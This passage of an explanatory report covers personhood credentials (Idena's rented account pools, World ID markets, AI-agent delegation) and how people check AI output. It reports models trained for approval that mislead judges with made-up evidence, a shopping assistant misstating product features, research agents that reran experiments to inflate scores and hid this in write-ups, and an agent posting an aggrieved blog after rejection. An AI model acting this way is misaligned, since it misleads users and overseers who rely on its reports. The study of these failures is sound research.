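The National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive government systems to look for algorithms it does not approve, including pairing-based cryptography and most elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, because the NSA still allows RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because earlier NSA guidance already specified the same choices.

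As Hurst says, the list by itself proves little. But Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Details may take a long time to emerge. Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped AI research into cryptography at the US government's request.

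If an attacker could solve the discrete logarithm problem on World's curves, they could make valid proofs for people who don't exist, without using an Orb. Old proofs would stay private, because a Groth16 proof hides the secret however much computing power the attacker has. But the attacker could work out the committee's key from its public value, which would undo the protection against leaked secrets. Some passports also carry elliptic-curve signatures, so a broader attack could let someone forge the documents that other issuers rely on.

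A large enough quantum computer would also break both RSA and elliptic curves. Researchers have known this since 1994, but nobody has built such a computer. An attack discovered by AI might work on ordinary computers, and whoever found it could keep it secret. Post-quantum schemes, which avoid the vulnerable mathematics, would help against both threats. An Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on two of these schemes, but it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

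The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026) reports that World's new proof software targets post-quantum security and that World ID began using it in April. However, World is considering Groth16 support for the next version because blockchains can check such proofs efficiently, and this would bring back the pairings. Adler and colleagues' assumption may well hold for the best cryptography, but a website has to check whether the credentials it accepts use that cryptography at every step.

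### One person, one pseudonym

Buterin raised an objection in June 2025 that even unbreakable cryptography would not answer. He approves of zero-knowledge proofs but argues that risks remain, "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property", according to Biometric Update.

Today Ana can post on a forum about her job under her own name and about her divorce under another. If the forum accepts only one tag per person, she has to post about both from one account or not post about one of them. If she uses one account for both, a colleague who recognises her from the posts about work can read everything else she has posted.

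Coercion makes this worse, because a government or an employer could demand Ana's secret, calculate her tag on every service, and check whether an account is hers. Without such a system, she could hand over one harmless account and deny having others, but a single tag per service leaves her no second account to offer.

A service can restore some of this freedom by allowing several pseudonyms. The phone adds a number to the calculation and proves that it lies between 1 and, say, 5:

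*tag = hash(secret, service name, number)*

Ana can then hold five accounts that the forum cannot connect, while a spammer runs out of accounts after five bans. This handles the problem of the divorce posts well, but it protects less well against coercion, because anyone with Ana's secret can calculate all five tags. It also doesn't suit a vote, where each person must have only one ballot.

Committee-based tags help a little more, since someone who forces Ana to hand over her secret can no longer identify her past accounts from the secret alone. But that person can usually also force her to unlock her phone and request the tags.

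Buterin would stop insisting that each person have exactly one identity. Charging for accounts would not be enough, because a rich attacker can buy thousands and a poor user may be unable to afford one. He thinks the cost should ideally rise with the square of the number of identities, so that a thousand cost a million times as much as one. No known system enforces such a price. He therefore favours a mixture of issuers and methods, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*. This resembles Adler and colleagues' design with several issuers, and it works only while no issuer becomes so common that websites stop accepting the others.

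Whether a credential gives a user more or less pseudonymity depends on what it replaces. If a forum used to let anyone register, limiting Ana to one tag reduces her pseudonymity, but she has far more privacy than before if the forum used to require a copy of her passport.

Users may not share Buterin's priorities. Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States and the European Union about personhood credentials. The features they wanted included government supervision of issuers, credentials that expire and periodic biometric checks. The study is too small to show how common these wishes are. Government supervision could help Ana trust an issuer, but it could also give a government that wants to know what she writes more power over that issuer.

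## Credentials that are sold, rented or lent to AI agents

A valid proof sent to a voting website shows that the sender has the secret of somebody who once enrolled, but not that the sender is that person. Ana may have enrolled at an iris scanner two years ago, and a program on a server in another country may now be using her secret to vote. Stricter enrolment would not catch this, because Ana is a real person and enrolled only once.

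### How a credential reaches other hands

The right defence depends partly on whether Ana wants her credential back. If a thief copies the secret from her phone, she will complain as soon as she notices, and the issuer can cancel the credential and give her a new one. If she sells it, she has no reason to complain, although the buyer has to trust her not to cancel it the next day. If she rents it out, she earns money each time and turns up for every check, so she looks like an ordinary user to the issuer.

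Coercion is harder to deal with. If an employer or a relative forces Ana to hand over her credential, she wants it back but may not dare to ask. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), Bryan Ford argues that people need digital participation rights that theft, loss or coercion cannot take away. A credential that Ana can hand over fails that standard. In 2005 Ari Juels and two colleagues proposed a partial remedy for online elections. The voter gives the coercer a decoy credential that seems to work, and the system silently discards the votes cast with it. This helps only if the voter received the real credential in private.

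Ana may also lend her credential, for example to an AI agent that buys her train tickets. The website then receives the same kind of proof as it would from a rented credential. The proof doesn't show whether the software is acting for Ana or for a renter.

### How operators took over accounts on Idena

The most detailed evidence on rental comes from Idena, the network whose members all solve picture puzzles at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its digital currency, so two of the three have a financial interest in the network whose failure they describe.

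Idena did keep bots out during this period. Members had to pass a new test every one to three weeks, and they earned currency for passing and for running a node, a program that helps maintain the network's records. Its designers had also anticipated the sale of accounts. The system locked 20% of an account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money, withdraw the locked sum and leave the buyer with a worthless account. Sellers of older accounts stood to gain more from this.

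These rules discouraged sales, so operators rented people instead. They paid participants in local currency to take the tests and controlled the accounts themselves, sometimes with modified software that hid the secret key from the participant. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. An Indonesian operator later had over 1,400 accounts. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether the children received any money or thought they were playing a game.

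The business was profitable because the work was short and wages were low. An account earned between about $2 and $14 per round for at most half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so half an hour of work would cost an operator $1.09 or $0.36. An operator who paid these wages could make a profit even in a low-paying round, but the researchers don't know what operators actually paid.

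At first nobody could count the rented accounts, because each one ran its own node and looked independent. In March 2021 Idena allowed accounts to join a pool openly and share one node. This saved operators money and made their pools visible. The share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% in June 2021 to 27% by May 2022.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the transactions of all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In all 31, they found accounts that joined or closed at the same moment or in quick succession, which suggests that one person was working through a list of keys. In nearly all, they also found earnings that flowed to the operator and never came back. Payments between pools showed that some shared an operator, leaving 23 separate operators. The table shows their position in May 2022.

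| Who controlled the accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest operators | about 19% | about 24% |
| All 23 operators | at least 40% | about 48% |
| Individuals outside any pool | about 27% | about 18% |

The researchers call the participants "puppets", but they have better evidence that keys were shared than that participants were exploited. Some participants may have knowingly paid an operator to save themselves trouble. The researchers consider this unlikely because they found no advertisements for such a service and no customer complaints, and because the operators of about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people. The distinction hardly matters for a vote, because the Indonesian operator could use over 1,400 accounts whether or not the participants felt cheated. The total may also be too low, because the researchers did not examine 84 pools of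 between 15 and 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network.

Idena avoided a takeover because each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained. Individuals outside the pools therefore held about 89% of the votes and could change the rules. But this protection relied on operators declaring their pools, which they did to save money. An operator who cared more about votes than costs could have kept the accounts separate.

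### Markets in World IDs

The evidence about World is much thinner. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified World accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID cost $30 at one point. These reports don't show how many accounts people bought, and the price may be very different now.

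World's main technical answer is to tie the credential to its owner. Its white paper proposes that the owner's phone check their face before each use, much as Apple's Face ID does, but concedes that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right software or that its camera input is real. The paper also says that owners can return to an Orb for a replacement, so anyone who bought a World ID would risk the seller replacing it. Replacement was still only planned when Ohlhaver and colleagues looked in December 2023. World has since added ways to replace keys, and its Zoom product compares faces.

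These measures should make theft and sale harder, but after Idena's designers made both harder, its operators turned to rental. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore regard an open trade in accounts as a sign that a system lacks basic protections, and as a possible first stage before rental. Idena is only one case, but any buyer who cannot rely on owning a credential has a reason to pay its owner to cooperate instead.

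### What an attack costs

Suppose an attacker needs *k* accounts and can rent each credential for the same price. The credential deters the attack only if:

*k × rental price > gain from the attack*

Dividing both sides by *k* shows that the rental price must exceed the gain per account. The table applies this to three invented attacks at two prices. The lower price, $5 for one use, is assumed and is several times the half-hour wages above. The higher is the $30 alleged for a World ID. In the first attack, a seller expects 50 fake reviews to add $2,000 in profit. In the second, a company gives $20 in tokens to every verified person. In the third, the losing side in an online vote is 2,000 votes behind and would gain $1 million by winning, so it rents 2,001 credentials from people who would not have voted.

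| Attack | Accounts | Gain | Cost at $5 | Cost at $30 | Price needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 50 | $2,000 | $250 | $1,500 | over $40 |
| Token giveaway | 1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | over $20 |
| Online vote | 2,001 | $1,000,000 | $10,005 | $60,030 | about $500 |

Whether the giveaway is worth attacking doesn't depend on the number of accounts, because each one costs the same and brings in $20. At a rental price of $5, the attacker makes $15 on each account and has no reason to stop at 1,000. But a credential holder who knew about the giveaway would not accept $5, because they could claim the $20 themselves. The attack therefore depends on people who don't know about the giveaway or can't easily claim the money, as Idena's operators depended on people who knew little about the network.

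The vote is the hardest to protect because the whole gain depends on a small number of extra votes, each worth about $500 to the attacker. That is far more than anyone is alleged to have charged for a World ID. The attacker may have to pay more as willing people run out, and 2,001 people would find it hard to keep a secret. However, the Indonesian operator's 1,400 accounts suggest that an attack of this size is still feasible. Swinging a national election with a margin of half a million votes would require a far larger and more visible operation.

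The credential makes the attack much more expensive. If the voting website relied on a CAPTCHA instead, 2,001 solves at $3 per 1,000 would cost about $6. Renting credentials at $5 each costs over 1,600 times as much, but the attack is still very profitable.

### Authentication farms and the value of limits

Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts to AI. They expect such farms wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts, and they compare them to paid CAPTCHA solving. A worker who solves CAPTCHAs can open a new account every minute. If a website accepts each credential only once, the same worker can supply only one account, so the operator has to find another person for the next one.

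Adler and colleagues therefore claim that limits greatly reduce the scale of deception but don't end it. Someone could still give their one verified dating profile to an AI agent and tell it to deceive people for money. But the agent would have one profile instead of hundreds, and the website could ban its owner for good. Similarly, somebody who spreads false stories from one verified account has no other accounts to make the stories look popular.

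This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it for a single website. The argument is weaker across many websites, because a farm with 500 people can open 500 accounts on each of 100 websites. The credential gives each website a different tag, which protects Ana from tracking but also prevents a ban on one website from affecting the farm's accounts on the other 99. If an attacker buys a World ID for $30 and uses it on 100 websites, each account costs 30 cents, and the 50 product reviews cost $15 instead of $1,500.

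### What the countermeasures cost

An issuer can make credentials expire, so a buyer needs the original owner at every renewal. This turns a sale into a rental, which is less convenient for attackers but, as Idena's operators found, still quite manageable for them. Honest users bear most of the burden. If World's roughly 18 million users each spent an hour a year returning to an Orb, the total would be about 18 million hours a year. Adler and colleagues still think short expiry dates may be easier for some issuers than repeatedly checking that a credential is with its rightful owner, because such checks are difficult to do without invading the owner's privacy.

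A website can also ask for a face match at each use. This stops a buyer who has the secret but not the face, provided the software detects injected video. It does not stop a rental, because the owner can look into the camera when the operator asks. If that takes a minute, the owner's time costs 1.2 cents at the Indonesian wage above. If the check rejects genuine users 3% of the time and Ana logs in weekly, it rejects her about three times every two years. Face matching also prevents her from leaving an agent to work alone.

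An issuer can also bind the credential to a phone by keeping the secret in the same protected hardware as the phone's attestation key. A thief then can't copy the secret, and a seller has to hand over the phone as well. But an operator can buy cheap phones, enrol people on them and keep the phones. Honest owners also lose the credential if they lose their phone, and people without an approved phone can't enrol.

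Revocation works best against sales. If Ana can cancel a sold credential whenever she likes, few people will pay much for it. Adler and colleagues point out that easy recovery also makes credentials less attractive to thieves, but that replacing them can become too easy. Ana could sell a credential, cancel it and enrol again. Doing so would also free her from old bans, as deletion does at World. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep more information about her.

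A website that forbids AI users can look for signs that an owner has handed over an account, such as activity at all hours of the day. Adler and colleagues expect websites to need such methods, since a check at registration can't show who uses the account later. But an agent can easily stop working at night, and a website that relies on behaviour must again keep improving its detection as agents learn to evade it, which credentials were meant to make unnecessary.

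Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest giving more weight to proposals supported by people who usually disagree, so that 1,400 accounts that always act together gain little from their number. Idena's rule of one vote per pool was a simple version of this. However, the system has to learn which people tend to agree, which is hard to reconcile with credentials designed to keep their activity separate. The weighting could also reduce the influence of a village or a trade union whose members agree for their own reasons.

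### Authorised delegation to AI agents

AI agents can also use people's credentials legitimately. Adler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people could use personhood credentials to vouch for their AI agents, and World now offers a toolkit for this called AgentKit. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, it lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. AgentKit works with x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment protocol for agents. According to ForkLog, which reproduces World's announcement of 17 March 2026, the agent can then confirm anonymously that it acts for a real person.

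Ana can delegate to an agent without giving it her secret. In a typical design, the agent has a secret key and a matching public key. Ana's phone signs a statement that the agent with this public key may spend up to $100 at a certain shop until Friday. The agent attaches the statement to its order and signs the order with its secret key. The shop checks both signatures. If the agent misbehaves, Ana can withdraw the statement without replacing her credential. The company that runs the agent can also sign its requests, so the shop can check whose software sent them.

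| Evidence | What the website learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | Which company runs the agent | Whose instructions it follows |
| Delegated personhood credential | An enrolled person's credential is behind it | Who the person is and whether they are supervising |
| Delegated authorisation | What the holder has allowed and until when | Whether the agent will act honestly or sensibly within those limits |

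World tested the limit per person by offering 500 free hats, one per person, to the owners of verified agents. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500 hats, and nobody got a second one by creating more agents. This was a useful demonstration that World can count people rather than agents, but a weak test against rental, because few people would pay to use someone else's credentials for a free hat.

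In October 2026 World combined AgentKit with its existing products in a package for banks. World called this its "first industry-specific push", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) lists the parts as the World ID app, the Zoom check and AgentKit. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as countering fraud with liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification.

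Before a bank lets an agent move money, it has to know that the agent acts for the customer who owns the money, not just for some unique person. The bank could record a tag when the customer opens an account and later accept only agents linked to the same tag. Even then, an agent with a valid credential might misread the customer's instructions, or a fraudster might trick it into paying the wrong person.

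The same limitation applies outside banking. DiResta gives the example of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that presented itself as a scientific coder, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. When the charting project matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published an aggrieved blog post. A personhood credential would not have prevented the post, but it could have let the project ban every agent belonging to the same person.

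DiResta, one of Adler's co-authors, expects the spread of agents to force websites to verify that a morally and legally accountable person is somewhere in the chain. A personhood credential alone can't provide legal accountability. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, someone harmed by an agent has to know whom to sue, and the credential is designed to hide its holder's identity.

Adler and colleagues argue that delegation would still help honest agents stand out. Owners with nothing to hide would link their agents to a credential, so websites would become suspicious of agents without one. Shared tags would also expose some tricks, such as a buyer sending several agents with very low offers to make a seller doubt what an item is worth. Both arguments are weaker if credentials are cheap to rent, because a dishonest owner could link each agent to a different person's credential and make them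 all look honest and independent.

Delegation could make rental easier. An operator with 500 paid participants would no longer need to hold their keys, because each participant could authorise one of the operator's agents. Idena's form of delegation made pools cheaper to run, and large pools then came to hold most of the accounts.

### Counting people without trusting them

Some critics object that being human is a poor proxy for being trustworthy. In *People vs AI*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, one participant says they trust their bank's chatbot to give useful advice, although it does not pretend to be human. They add that a state's certificate of humanity would be only as reliable as the state, which would surely make exceptions for law enforcement.

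The first point is right about many everyday uses. People commit fraud and chatbots can give sound advice, so a customer learns very little from a "human" badge about whether advice is good. Someone who takes the badge as a sign of honesty may be easier to deceive. The point about issuers is also sound, though a website that accepts several issuers depends less on any one state.

The strongest case for personhood credentials is that websites need to count people, whether or not those people are trustworthy. A dishonest or badly informed voter still deserves exactly one vote. A forum can't predict who will post abuse, but if it can recognise people who return, it has to ban each abuser only once. A company that gives away one free trial per person has no need to judge the customer's character. For the same reason, someone whose chatbot behaves well is not entitled to be counted a second time.

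A count of credentials is useful for a vote only if each credential represents a separate decision. Idena's count of people in May 2022 was roughly right, because bots had failed and few people could manage more than one account. But 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts, so the count badly overstated how many people were making their own choices.

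## People judging whether an AI's answer is right

The engineer who asked an AI system for payment code has to judge whether the four hundred lines it wrote are right. The AI's developer relied on similar judgments much earlier, because people's opinions of a model's answers help determine how it behaves.

### How human judgments train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *The Polite Liar* (2025) divides into three stages. The developer first trains the model to imitate good example answers. People then pick the better of two answers, many times over, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

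The reward model gives every answer a number. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The developer fits the scores to the choices people made, so whether an answer is right affects its score only if it affected those choices. If people pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the wrong answer scores one point higher.

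Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of answers overall. The model could raise this to 70% by getting two thirds of its answers right, or by still getting half right but making its wrong answers convincing enough that judges approve 50% of them. Because both changes raise approval equally, training can push the model towards whichever is easier to learn.

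Judges have preferences that a model can exploit. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues analyzed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. *The Polite Liar* argues that judges also mark down answers that admit uncertainty, though it offers no measurements of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users excessively.

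### An experiment with misled judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a short Python program and could run it on their own test cases.

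The researchers compared judgments of each model's output before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests. The false accept rates in the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

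| Task and reward | Judges' error rate before | After | False accept rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, judges did worse than chance after training. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. Afterwards, they were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the student wrote, whereas earlier ones usually failed the first.

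These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and later work has cast doubt on the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

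Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little but still didn't show the original pattern, so the cuts were not the only cause. They repeated only this setting and did not use human judges. Wen and colleagues, whose paper doesn't mention the limited information, told them it was an intended part of the design.

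The judges in 2024 did accept more wrong answers after the model's training. But in the reading task, the training rewarded persuasion and the right answer was almost impossible to find, so the result is weak evidence about competent training. The programming result is stronger but has a similar flaw. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

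### Later evidence on training for approval

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied an assistant that helps people shop. The shopper could see only the prices of three products and asked for one with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, then used another language model to classify what the assistant told the shopper. The table shows how often a small Llama model said the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

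| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had stopped reporting what it treated as true, not that it had become much more confused about the products. A shopper who likes a recommendation but has not yet received the product is a very poor judge of whether the assistant told the truth. Chandna and colleagues distinguish such user feedback from the judgments of people hired to assess answers, and accept that user feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people.

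Training can also reduce the problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Meta built on the same base. The one with newer training gave in to users' mistaken views about a tenth as often. Wen and colleagues also found that models misled judges far less often when they were rewarded for actual correctness. But a developer can reward correctness only where someone or something can establish it.

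### When checking is easier than producing

Factoring shows how much harder it can be to produce an answer than to check it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. If the number is the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search could take about 455 million divisions, but the check is still one multiplication, which a person could do on paper. Faster methods exist, but no published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

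A person can check the factors an AI gives for a number by multiplying them, but this works only when the AI has found some. If the AI says the number is prime, the person needs a different certificate, meaning evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Mathematicians have devised one for prime numbers, but most questions people ask an AI have no certificate of any kind.

A long report is a typical example of an AI answer that is hard to check. Suppose an AI writes a market analysis with 100 factual statements, three of which are wrong, and each statement takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. A reader who checks 20 at random spends more than three hours and still has a 51% chance of missing all three errors. Checking every statement still would not reveal a competitor that the report left out.

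A research claim can be even harder to check. If an AI reports that a new training method works better than the old one, a reader can look for mistakes in the write-up. But confirming the result may require rerunning the experiments, which takes about as much time and computing power as running them the first time.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A long mathematical proof can take an expert months to read. Proof assistants remove most of that work. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used one, a small core called the kernel does the final checking.

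*Automation and Validation* points out that a bug in a proof checker's kernel would let a false result through only if the faulty proof happened to exploit it. People are far more likely to prove a statement other than the one they intended. Formal proofs were long too tedious and expensive for most purposes, but AI systems can now write them.

A recent example concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes about N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that about N times the square root of log N operations are enough, and that no method can do substantially better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the 41-page paper and the accompanying Lean proof.

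A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read its short formal statement instead of following the 41 pages, because Lean has checked everything between the definitions in the statement and the conclusion. The statement defines a gate as a step that forms a weighted sum of two values already available, and it measures a transform by the smallest number of gates that computes it exactly. The reader also has to confirm that the transform in the statement is the ordinary Fourier transform.

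Reading the definitions carefully matters because a small change can make a theorem worthless. If the statement let a gate add any number of values at once, N gates would be enough, because each of the N outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs. Lean would accept a proof of this in a few lines, and someone who read only the headline would think the Fourier transform now took almost no computation.

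Even with the right definitions, a reader can take the theorem to mean more than it does. It counts only gates and leaves out the time spent moving data and using memory, which is most of the running time on a real computer. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the speedup could be at most four- or fivefold even if moving data and using memory took no time. The Lean proof also does not cover the paper's conclusion about multiplying polynomials.

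Outsiders can repeat the mechanical part without understanding the argument. According to Maier, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof within a day, using about four hours of computing on an Apple machine, and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from one half to one third, and the altered statement failed the check.

OpenAI released a companion result on the same day about how many operations it takes to multiply two large matrices (tables of numbers). Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* notes that only part of that paper came with a machine-checked proof. One part of the paper gives a minimum size for certain networks that test whether a list contains duplicates. OpenAI's Lean code covers these networks but not ordinary logic circuits.

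The project Go Check Yourself rebuilt the code, ran it through two separately written checkers and wrote its own Lean proof to connect the networks with circuits (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Somebody first had to compare the paper's claims with the formal statements to find the gap.

### Proofs that arrive without a formal check

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers from that release, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and repeats OpenAI's warning that not every result has a Lean proof and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

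If checking each paper took an expert two weeks, one person would need more than seven years to check all 188. In practice the work would fall to the few specialists who know each subject, and they have their own research to do.

One of the papers gives a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible. David Harvey of UNSW Sydney, who found the previous fastest method with Joris van der Hoeven, is one of the people best placed to judge it. About two weeks after the release, Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the bound plausible but had not checked most of the details. Harvey had relied on long discussions with another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to get even that far.

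When a mathematician submits a paper, readers can normally assume that at least the author understands it. Harvey doubts that most of OpenAI's staff understand the papers they released. The first specialist to read such a proof may therefore be the first person to follow it, and can't ask the author what a puzzling step means. With a Lean proof, Harvey wouldn't have to search for errors, but would still have to work out why the method is faster.

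### Research that no proof assistant can check

Most research has no formal statement to prove. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training language models, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After adjustment for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

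The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly around the old method's score, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points higher on average, and a reader who sees only that score will think the method works. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

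Owen and Bye could correct the scores because they had the models' notes and the records of every run. Someone with only the finished paper would have had much less evidence. The two write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods had little effect or relied on earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

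Scientific journals and conferences usually rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication. It is an unreliable check even on human work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its own process in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

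In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for better judges. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

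The agents read the literature, fixed their own computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was weak. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful ones existed. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar faults.

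These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So not every research agent produces inflated reports like those in Epoch AI's test, but readers still have to find out whether the report they received is inflated.

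An AI reviewer that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can judge research better than it can produce it. Measuring the reviewer's false reject rate would require some good papers.

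The human judges were reliable largely because they had already spent months on the same questions. Checking took them little effort only because they had first done the work of producing an answer. A company that gives an AI a new question has no judges who have done this work, and it would have less reason to ask the AI if it had them.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it graded models on its staff's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average, and that this kind of grading takes more work than most standard tests. A follow-up a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People who do a job every day can judge such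 work well, but grading it takes time away from their job.

### Code that passes its tests

Engineers can run code to check it, which seems to make it easier to check than research, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, three tests chosen at random will miss it 97% of the time, and 34 will miss it 71% of the time. An engineer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who knows where programs usually go wrong can choose tests that work much better than random ones, but the students in Wen and colleagues' pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

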